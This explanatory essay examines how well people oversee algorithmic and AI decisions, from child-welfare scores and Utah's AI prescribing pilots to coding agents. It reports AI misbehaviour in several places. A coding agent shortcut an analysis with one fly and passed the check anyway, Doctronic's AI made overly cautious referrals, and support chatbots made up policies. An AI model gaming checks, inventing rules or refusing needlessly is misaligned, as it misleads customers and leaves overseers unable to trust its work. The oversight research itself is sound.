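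A court can hardly establish whether one doctor agreed with one recommendation out of bias or because it seemed right, but measuring how often a group of doctors corrects mistakes is much easier. Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker (2024) propose assessing overseers with signal detection theory. An insurer could take old claims that outside reviewers had found to be wrongly refused, mix them into the ordinary queue and count how many of the refusals its doctors corrected. A regulator could require the insurer to publish the result and the average time per claim.

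Such a test would almost immediately expose a process like the one ProPublica described. It would be less reliable if the insurer knew when the test was coming, because the insurer could reduce the workload for a month.

Green's first demand, that an organisation justify using the tool at all, addresses a problem that testing the reviewers could miss. The second doctor in van Terheyden's case seems to have applied Cigna's criteria as intended, but an outside reviewer rejected the decision. If the insurer's own policy defines the right answer, its doctors can catch every error by that standard and still refuse tests that patients need.

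## Caseworkers who can overrule an algorithm's score

Unlike Cigna's doctors, who reportedly lacked the time and information to check a refusal, child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had both. For two and a half years, a software fault gave some of them wrong risk scores without their knowledge. Their decisions in that period are the strongest evidence so far that workers in a real service can keep correcting a system's errors.

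The county, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports that a child may be at risk. A call screener decides whether to send an investigator to the family. State law requires an investigation for some serious allegations, such as sexual abuse, so screeners mainly have discretion over suspected neglect.

Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given screeners a risk score from 1 to 20. The original version used records from welfare, criminal justice and health services to predict whether someone would report the child again and whether the child would be placed outside the home. If the placement score was 18 or higher, the tool flagged the report for investigation, and a screener who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval.

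### Wrong scores that nobody knew about

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the fault arose when the tool looked up a family's records. Some database queries returned zero instead of the true value, so a parent with several earlier reports could appear to have none. Most of the resulting errors were small, and they tended to make the score too low.

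De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score each screener saw with the score the tool should have shown. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners ordered an investigation in almost 60% of cases where the score was too low and in about 30% of the others, so they were not following the tool blindly. The investigations supported their judgement, as the county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators do not see the score, so it is unlikely to have influenced them.

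Screeners were worse at resisting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated reports with these scores about as often as reports with correct scores. They overruled 34% of all flags and 43% of the flags that the tool should not have shown.

The screeners did not ignore the tool. After its launch, the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71% for reports that deserved a flag, and fell for reports with low and moderate scores. This matters because screeners who ignored the tool would also have seemed to correct its errors.

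The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), later strengthened the analysis. They point out that the fault did not affect families at random. A lost history matters only for families that have one, for example, so the families with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. Among reports with the same correct score and similar allegations, the odds of an investigation were still about 1.7 times as high if the displayed score was too low. The odds that an investigated family would then receive services or have an old case reopened were about 2.8 times as high.

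These results show that screeners made good use of other information, but not that they realised a score was wrong. A screener who hears an alarming account on the phone will send an investigator whatever the score is, and may correct an error without detecting it.

The evidence on wrong flags is much weaker, because Fogliato and colleagues found only 41 of them. The 43% rate therefore has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and its difference from 34% could easily be due to chance. Wrongly flagged reports had about 2.4 times the odds of an investigation compared with unflagged reports that had the same correct score, but this result was not statistically significant by the researchers' threshold. Screeners may have resisted wrong flags more than right ones and still been influenced by some of them.

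Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the screeners were unaware of the fault and that the county did not fix it until February 2019. People can evidently make up for errors in individual cases without discovering their common cause. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. A zero beside the name of a parent with a long record would have looked odd. But they also suggest that screeners might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

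### What helped the screeners

Screeners still had the call itself and the county's records, which showed the family's true history despite the fault. They also had time. Cheng and Chouldechova report that a call takes 25 to 35 minutes on average, including the written report, and that the tool shows its score only after the screener has entered the details. Screeners had therefore already done much of the thinking that Endsley and Kiris's participants could skip when an expert system advised them.

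Their main job was also to make a decision about a family, and the score was one thing to consider. People whose only job is to check an AI can find it much harder to stay engaged. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

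Allegheny's screeners could overrule most scores themselves, but for a flagged report they had to persuade a supervisor. This requirement lowers *c*, the chance that an error they have spotted gets corrected. It may also explain why the only sign of automation bias in the 2022 analysis concerned the flags.

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought experience might have helped too, because many screeners had learned to interpret the records before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 reports before the launch and 300 after it, with those who had started later. The newer screeners followed the scores more closely, but there was no evidence that they were worse at making up for the tool's errors. This is only mildly reassuring about Bainbridge's worry that later generations would lack the skills to take over, because the newer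 screeners had worked with the tool for less than two years when the data on wrong scores ended.

These conditions were all present at once, so the Allegheny studies cannot show which mattered most. They are also a weak test of whether attention declines as a system proves reliable. The tool predicts uncertain events from old records, without information about the current allegation, so screeners had good reason to question it every day.

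### Workers correcting the tool, and the tool correcting workers

Later research on Allegheny examined whether screeners also corrected for racial disparities in the scores. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. Among children whose cases were open to discretion, it would have sent investigators to 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Screeners who used the tool sent investigators to 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

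Part of that difference arises because the hypothetical automatic rule investigates more families overall. When Fogliato and colleagues kept the number of investigations the same, the gap between reports involving Black children and other reports was still larger for the tool alone (15 points) than for screeners using it (9 points). The difference came from the other information screeners considered. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, describes a worker who dismissed a prison sentence from ten years earlier as irrelevant to a family's current situation.

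Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say whether the screeners or the tool were more accurate. In their original analysis, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and the screeners were right for 46.5%. After the county supplied corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the screeners. Accuracy is also hard to define here, because an investigation can change what happens to the child.

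Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared screeners' decisions before and after the launch of the tool, which Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build. In 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, the racial gap in investigations was 10.9 percentage points before the launch and fell by 3.3 points after it. The gap fell most among reports with the highest scores, for which the tool recommends an investigation by default. Fogliato and colleagues had found no change in the gap, but they used fewer years of data.

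The tool reduced the disparities that screeners had produced without it, and the screeners' involvement seems to have kept disparities below what the tool would have produced alone. These findings are compatible because they use different baselines.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also measured missed cases, which they defined as those where screeners closed a report without an investigation but a child entered foster care within six months. After the launch, the rate fell by 22% for reports involving white children and by 11% for those involving Black children. The improvement came from high-risk reports, so the default probably stopped screeners from closing some serious cases, though it may also have led them to accept a few wrong flags. Allegheny's choice to make overruling harder makes sense if a missed case of serious neglect is much worse than an unnecessary investigation.

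A randomised trial in a Colorado county gives better evidence about cause and effect. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, studied 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. They could consult a similar score for a random selection of households, and did so in at least 73% of cases. Children in those households had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall or more families with high scores.

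A combined measure of harm also improved, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers had not specified in advance how they would combine its parts. According to notes from team meetings, teams talked more about matters the score did not cover, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances, when the score was available, which may explain the improvement. Because the score summarised the family's history, workers may have spent less effort searching old records and paid more attention to the current allegation.

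Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to estimate this because the county could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide. The trial does show that giving workers a score does not necessarily make them passive.

### Polish clerks who almost never changed the result

Polish job centres used to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person and chose their answers from fixed lists on a computer. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin. The computer then assigned a profile. About 2% of people got the first, 65% the second and 33% the third, which offered the least help.

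Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. They said they lacked time to reconsider the result and feared having to justify a change. This is the reverse of Le and Kunz's monitoring accountability, because the clerks expected to be questioned only if they changed the result.

Despite the low rate, many job centres were unhappy with the system. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an official evaluation found that 44% of centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in the third profile.

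The rate may also make the clerks look more passive than they were. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a study of the job centres, found that clerks had to make many judgements about people while entering their answers. A clerk who thought someone needed training could perhaps choose an answer that led to a better profile. The computer would then give the result the clerk wanted, and the statistics would record no change.

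### How to interpret an override rate

An override rate is the share of a system's outputs that people change. Managers and regulators can easily measure it, but it isn't very informative by itself. In the following invented example, three offices each review 1,000 yes-or-no decisions made by a computer. Overruling a wrong decision corrects it, and overruling a right one creates an error.

| Office | Override rate | Wrong decisions overruled | Right decisions overruled | Errors before review | Errors after review |
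|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9 of 10 (90%) | 1 of 990 (0.1%) | 10 | 2 |
| B | 1% | 1 of 100 (1%) | 9 of 900 (1%) | 100 | 108 |
| C | 40% | 40 of 100 (40%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | 100 | 420 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but A's reviewers catch almost every error, while B's do no better than if they picked cases at random. Office C's reviewers look much more independent than those in A or B but do far more damage. They overrule right and wrong decisions equally often, which means they cannot tell them apart. In signal detection terms, B and C both have a sensitivity of zero and differ only in how readily their reviewers object.

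The useful comparison is therefore between how often caseworkers override wrong outputs and how often they override right ones. The first rate is the catch rate if the overrides correct the errors. Poland's overall override rate of less than 1% is compatible with A or B. The job centres' complaints make A unlikely but do not rule it out.

In Allegheny, researchers could make the comparison because the software fault produced wrong scores and they could recalculate the correct ones. But a wrong score did not always mean a wrong decision. A family might need an investigation because of what the caller said, whether its correct score was 8 or 18. The later decisions about services are therefore important evidence.

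Most employers will have to create the comparison themselves, and a small audit will not be enough if errors are rare. At office A's error rate, an auditor who rechecks 100 random decisions can expect to find one error, which is too few to estimate how many the reviewers catch. Planting known errors, as airports do, is quicker.

### Professionals with fair and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment that resembles office C. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to. An AI recommended applicants, and the researchers had programmed it to be either fair or discriminatory.

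Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Although they often disagreed with the AI, the discriminatory AI still led to discriminatory results. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission unit that published a summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough and may even perpetuate discrimination.

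Equal rates for the two systems do not quite prove that people failed to notice any biased advice, because a discriminatory AI can still give sound advice about most applicants. If one recommendation in ten were biased, and professionals rejected 55% of those and 45% of the rest, their overall rejection rate would be 46%, which is hard to distinguish from 45%. The hiring and lending decisions are better evidence, and the discrimination persisted in them.

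The fair AI reduced gender bias in those decisions but not bias against applicants of other nationalities. A reviewer can reject a fair recommendation because they prefer a different applicant for a discriminatory reason. A reviewer with the same bias as the AI will see nothing wrong with its advice, however carefully they read it.

Discrimination is also harder to correct than most of Allegheny's wrong scores because a single case rarely reveals it. A screener could learn from one call that a family was in more danger than its score implied. But a recruiter who sees the AI prefer one qualified man to one qualified woman usually cannot tell whether the AI is biased, because there may be a good reason for that choice. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares how the AI treats similar men and women across hundreds of applications.

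## Services that reduce or remove human review on purpose

If people catch few errors when they have to check everything, an organisation could let most of the system's decisions take effect without human review and have someone examine a random sample closely. A large enough sample could also reveal bias that is invisible in single cases.

Suppose a doctor has 500 minutes to review 1,000 prescriptions from an AI, ten of which are wrong. The doctor can spend 30 seconds on each prescription, or five minutes on each of 100. If a quick look catches 20% of errors and a careful one catches 80%, the doctor would catch an average of two errors by checking everything quickly and 0.8 by checking the sample carefully. Sampling would catch more only if a quick look caught fewer than 8% of errors. A rate that low is plausible at Cigna's reported 1.2 seconds per case, but less so at 30 seconds.

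Sampling gives the organisation a better idea of how often the AI is wrong, though it isn't usually a better way to stop individual errors. A doctor who skims every prescription and finds two errors can't tell whether there were two or twenty. A careful check leaves less doubt about the cases it covers, and the organisation can use repeated samples to decide when to fix a fault or bring back full review. The organisation also knows, as it would with full automation, that nobody has checked the other 900 prescriptions.

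The plan makes sense only if errors among the unread prescriptions do little harm. Wulf and colleagues set the same condition for full automation.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Since 5 October 2026, adults in Utah have been able to get a first prescription for acne from an AI run by the New York company Nolla Health. They fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. Within about 15 minutes they receive a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

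Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state relaxes its rules for Nolla for 12 months, without endorsing the product. Human review decreases in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
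| 2 | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor | – |

This description comes from the company and largely matches the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead reports daily reviews in stage 2 and a weekly sample in stage 3.

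To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Given the minimum stage lengths, sampling cannot begin before 28 December 2026. As of early December, doctors should still be reviewing every prescription, and the pilot has no published results yet.

The state has limited the damage an error could do. The AI may choose only from low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. Fixed rules block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a condition that makes the treatment unsafe.

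These limits work without anyone's attention, but they depend on what patients enter. If a patient doesn't yet know that she is pregnant, the rule won't stop the prescription. A doctor who reads the same questionnaire won't stop it either, so full review would do little to prevent this error.

Every prescription goes out under the licence of a supervising doctor, including those that no doctor will read. Cigna's refusals also carried the signatures of doctors who reportedly hadn't read the files. But Utah has published the arrangement, and nobody has to pretend that the doctor checked each case. Patients must give informed consent and can ask to speak to a doctor at any time for free.

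### What Utah can learn from 100 patients

Suppose the doctors find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. If the AI's true error rate is *e*, the chance of *n* correct prescriptions in a row is (1 − *e*)^*n*. The highest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a run solves

(1 − *e*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *e* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a review of n cases finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is 3% for 100 cases and 0.6% for 500.

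A 3% error rate would mean one wrong prescription for every 33 patients. That may be acceptable if the mistake is a cream that doesn't work very well, but not if it can cause lasting harm.

These bounds assume that the reviewers spot every error. If they spot only a share *d*, the bound rises to about 3/(*n* × *d*). In Biro's simulation of AI-drafted replies to patients, at most 35% of doctors caught any given planted error. If one reviewer with that detection rate found no errors in 100 cases, the bound would be 8.6%. Two reviewers who miss errors independently would together catch 58%, which would lower the bound to 5.2%. With one reviewer and 500 cases, it would be 1.7%.

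Nolla's doctors may do much better than 35%, since they choose among a few treatments for one condition. The state could find out by planting errors in the queue, as airports test their screeners with fake weapons.

The AI can also pass the pilot if doctors disagree with five of its first 100 prescriptions (95% agreement), a result compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 10%. If doctors would disagree with an AI 8% of the time in the long run, it would still have an 18% chance of passing.

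The rule about serious adverse events is stricter, but these events are so rare that meeting it in a small group proves little. If a treatment caused one such event in every 1,000 patients, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among 500.

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla also tested the system on more than 10,000 earlier cases, according to its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul. Nolla states that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. A test that large could give a much tighter bound than the pilot if the cases resemble Utah's patients and reviewers checked them carefully. But 96% agreement means up to 400 disagreements in 10,000 cases, and the number that were the AI's mistakes matters more than the total.

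### When doctors disagree with each other

An older Utah pilot shows how hard it is to tell a disagreement from an error. Since January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic has processed prescription renewals for 191 common drugs. A doctor reviewed every request in the first five months.

Doctronic's AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, but a second doctor who reviewed the case usually thought it unnecessary. Agreement rises to 97% if either doctor's approval is enough, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

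The same AI would fail the 95% standard in Nolla's pilot under the first count and pass it under the second. The second count is more lenient because cases are reviewed again when a doctor objects to the AI's decision, but not when a doctor wrongly approves it.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging about the AI, but it also means the doctors' approvals don't directly show its error rate. Doctronic's own doctors supplied the figures, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't ask about a new symptom, both doctors could approve the renewal in good faith. The state has started an independent review.

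*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy after about three months, says the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic had rated the reported disagreements between its AI and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at worst.

In April, 11 of the medical board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, explaining in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. This was a good reason not to stop the pilot then, but it doesn't address the board's worry about what happens once the AI renews prescriptions by itself, because the pilot is meant to reduce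 doctors' review.

### When the cases change

Evidence from one set of cases may not apply to the next if a company adjusts its AI in between. Doctronic's AI referred 28% of requests to a doctor instead of recommending a renewal, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more.

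If the AI approved all the requests it had referred unnecessarily, the share of renewals would rise from 72% to about 81%. The AI had considered these added cases doubtful, so the earlier 91% agreement would be a poor guide to them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state's office welcomed the AI's caution and was not in a hurry to reduce it.

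Utah has already corrected one weakness of this kind. It originally let Doctronic leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but now requires 250 for each group of drugs. Under the old rule, an AI that was dangerous with one group of drugs could have passed because of its good record with the others. With no errors in 250 prescriptions, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.2% for the drugs as a whole. But if those prescriptions were spread evenly over ten groups, each group would have only 25, and its upper bound would be about 11%.

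The same caution applies if Nolla expands. Fadul hopes to offer the service to patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, uses the term "scope creep" for the general danger that a vendor may be able to change an AI tool significantly after an organisation adopts it, without the scrutiny the tool received at first. A clean record with acne creams would be weak evidence that the AI can screen women well for the risks of a contraceptive pill.

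### What a sample can detect

Once Nolla reaches stage 3, no one will review most of its prescriptions. If it issues 200 a month, a 10% sample contains 20. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. The table gives the chance for other error rates and sample sizes, again assuming that the reviewer recognises every error.

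| True error rate | Sample of 20 | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | Almost 100% |

A monthly sample of 20 is therefore reasonably good at revealing a sudden jump to a 5% error rate, but poor at distinguishing a 1% error rate from a perfect record. At 1%, the reviewer would need about 15 months of samples, longer than the whole pilot, to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. If the reviewer caught only 35% of errors, the chance of finding one in any month would fall from 18% to 7%.

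How much a service can learn from a sample depends mainly on the number of cases reviewed rather than the percentage. A service with 20,000 prescriptions a month could learn a lot from reviewing 10% of them, whereas one with 200 might need to keep reviewing nearly all of them. A fixed minimum, such as 300 cases before each reduction in review, would suit a small service better than a fixed percentage.

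Even a perfect reviewer of a random 10% sample would also catch only about a tenth of the errors, and in stage 3 the patient may already be using the cream before the review. Reviewing every reported side effect should help, as should Nolla's weekly patient check-ins. Patients will notice if their skin burns or their acne doesn't improve, but they are less likely to realise that they have a different skin condition or that another treatment would have worked faster.

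If something goes badly wrong, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, pause the AI's independent prescribing and return to full review. At five minutes per case, reviewing 10% of 2,000 monthly prescriptions takes about 17 hours, while reviewing all of them takes about 167. A company with only enough doctors to review the sample would have to stop taking patients or rush the reviews.

### Chatbots with no reviewer

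Customer support chatbots often answer people directly, without an initial period when a person approves every reply. They also usually have more freedom than Nolla's AI, which can only pick from a list.

In April 2025, users of the programming tool Cursor found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed support and got a reply signed "Sam", saying that a subscription covered only one device. Sam was an AI system, and it had made up the policy. The user posted the answer on Reddit, where other customers complained and some said they were cancelling. About three hours later, someone from the company replied that no such policy existed. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised, refunded the user and promised to label AI replies.

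The customer had no reason to doubt the reply, and Cursor learned of the mistake quickly only because people complained publicly. If the customer had bought a second subscription without complaining, Cursor might have taken the payment as a sign that nothing was wrong.

An earlier case took much longer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline did not allow applications after travel, as a page linked in the chatbot's answer explained. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and discovered the mistake when Air Canada refused the refund.

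An Air Canada employee admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot's answer had been misleading, but the airline didn't pay. A year later, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

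When a service removes its own reviewers, someone still has to find the errors. If the company doesn't, its customers have to, and they know less about its policies. Moffatt did everything one could expect of a customer, including keeping a screenshot, and still waited about 15 months for the money. Many people would have given up, as many of Cigna's patients reportedly did.

Utah bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's output, and requires it to carry insurance for such harm or be able to pay for it itself. This gives the company a reason to look for errors that patients haven't reported, but only if enough injured patients would recognise the cause and make a claim.

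A monthly sample would probably not have caught either chatbot's mistake in time. If one chat in 10,000 concerned bereavement fares, a random sample of 300 would have had a 3% chance of including one. Cursor's problem arose suddenly, when a product fault prompted a question its bot couldn't answer correctly. Air Canada could have learned more by asking its chatbot about each fare rule and comparing the answers with the published policy. Cursor could have sent any new kind of complaint to a person until someone had written a correct answer.

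## People supervising AI agents that carry out whole tasks

Cursor's and Air Canada's chatbots could give customers wrong information but could not act on it. An AI agent can, because it plans a task of many steps and carries it out with software tools. Suppose the retailer replaces its report-writing system with an agent that reads the customer's message, looks up the order, calculates the refund, pays it and emails the customer. A representative could approve every step, approve the agent's plan before it starts, or check the finished result.

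In the original refund case, the representative compared one report with one message. When an agent carries out the whole task, an error could be in any step, and the representative has done none of them. If the agent's closing summary lists a £40 refund for a faulty kettle, the representative can't tell from it whether the agent used the price on the customer's receipt or the current catalogue price.

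The full record of an agent's work can be too long to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read.

Approving a plan is quicker, but the agent may not keep to it. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a person can agree with an agent about the situation and still lose oversight, because the agent revises its steps as it works. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers nevertheless treated an agent's plan as an accurate description of what it would do.

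People who check only an agent's result can also miss a faulty method. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off by averaging the speeds for each fly and then across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the laboratory's tolerance, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

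Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four conditions, which in the refund case might look like this:

- **Knowledge:** the representative knows that the agent sometimes confuses old and current prices.
- **Observation:** they can see which price it used.
- **Control:** they can limit how much it may pay without approval.
- **Intervention:** they can stop a wrong payment before the money leaves.

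According to Passi and Singh, the companies that build agents focus on intervention, with pause buttons and approval prompts, and neglect knowledge and observation. A pause button doesn't help a representative who can't tell when to press it. In the catch rate, knowledge and observation mainly raise *d*, while control and intervention raise *c*. A representative could be fully alert and still lack all four conditions. Passi and Singh base their framework on fieldwork, but they did not test whether meeting the conditions makes people catch more errors.

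The laboratory's work also shows how a small amount of well-chosen information can help. When an agent analysed how flies walk, the lead researcher checked a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. But the plot could still look right if every label was off by one frame, which could happen when the agent moved data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one.

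### Approving one step after another

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command, which can lead to the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Like the override rates of Polish job centres, this figure doesn't show whether people are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve, but they can do so because they prefer a different approach rather than because they found an error.

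Anthropic also ran a test with planted errors, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

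That decline is steep, but it explains few of the misses. If testers had refused 17% of the dangerous commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, and about 874 would still have got through. Either people were already approving commands without reading them when the session began, perhaps from habits formed at work, or they read the commands and did not recognise the danger.

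The testers also had less to lose than a developer at work, because they worked in a test environment, not on their own code. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points. Anthropic does not say whether it chose those points at random.

The company used the results to support replacing most permission requests with "auto mode", in which an AI classifier blocks risky commands and lets the rest run. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands in the test. In August 2026 auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team subscriptions, which moves the user from in the loop to on the loop. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor similarly justify their own automated reviewer by saying that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Both companies sell agents that are more useful when they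 run without interruption, so an independent test would be useful.

In Anthropic's test, testers had refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but its results suggest that such a review should involve more than another permission request.

### Finished code that looked fine

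Reviewing finished work avoids the stream of requests, but people can still miss errors in it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who had at least basic Python skills. Each participant did six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another and code with a visible failure for the third.

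Automated checks passed the correct code and the code with silent defects, but failed the third kind, with a comment that pointed to the problem. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

One task resembled the work of a refund desk. The agent had to write code that added up a customer's approved charges and subtracted refunds, but the defective version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it immediately, because the total should have been zero.

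Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Average confidence in the first round was almost as high for missed defects (4.12) as for fixed ones (4.30). The visible failures are a weaker test of oversight because participants could not submit their code until it passed the checks.

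Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| What happened | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory automated checks | 6 |
| Made generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that was unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it successfully | 4 |
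| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of 71 attempts (*a* = 92%), recognised the defect in 32 of those 65 (*d* = 49%), and fixed it in 28 of those 32 (*c* = 88%). Multiplying the three rates gives the 39% catch rate. In most of the failed attempts, participants made extra checks but did not recognise the defect.

Inattention could still explain many of the 43 failures. In six, people made no further check. Another 23 involved generic checks, and someone who asks the agent to check its own code may be saving effort or may not know what else to try. Low effort therefore explains between six and 29 failures, depending on how many of the generic checks were due to it. The other 14 failures came after participants had tested something specific, so a reminder to check probably would not have helped them much.

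The share of silent defects that programmers fixed rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Participants also did better in the second round without checking more often. They went beyond the compulsory checks in 92% of attempts in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had performed. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. This suspicion may have led people to think harder about what could be wrong, though practice may also have helped.

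A visible failure may have had a similar but brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty, from 8% fixed in one task to 75% in another. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure.

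### What an observer can see

The participants wore eye-tracking glasses and a watch that measured heart and breathing activity. If they missed defects because of a visible loss of attention, these measurements might have shown it.

People's eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed a defect than when they missed one (147 against 167), but this seems to reflect differences between people. The 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other showed the opposite pattern, with about seven more points per minute during the successful task. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish success from failure either.

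Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have helped the others. Successful participants also spent a larger share of the task without typing, 62% compared with 43%. They may have been reading and thinking, or waiting for the agent to make a correction.

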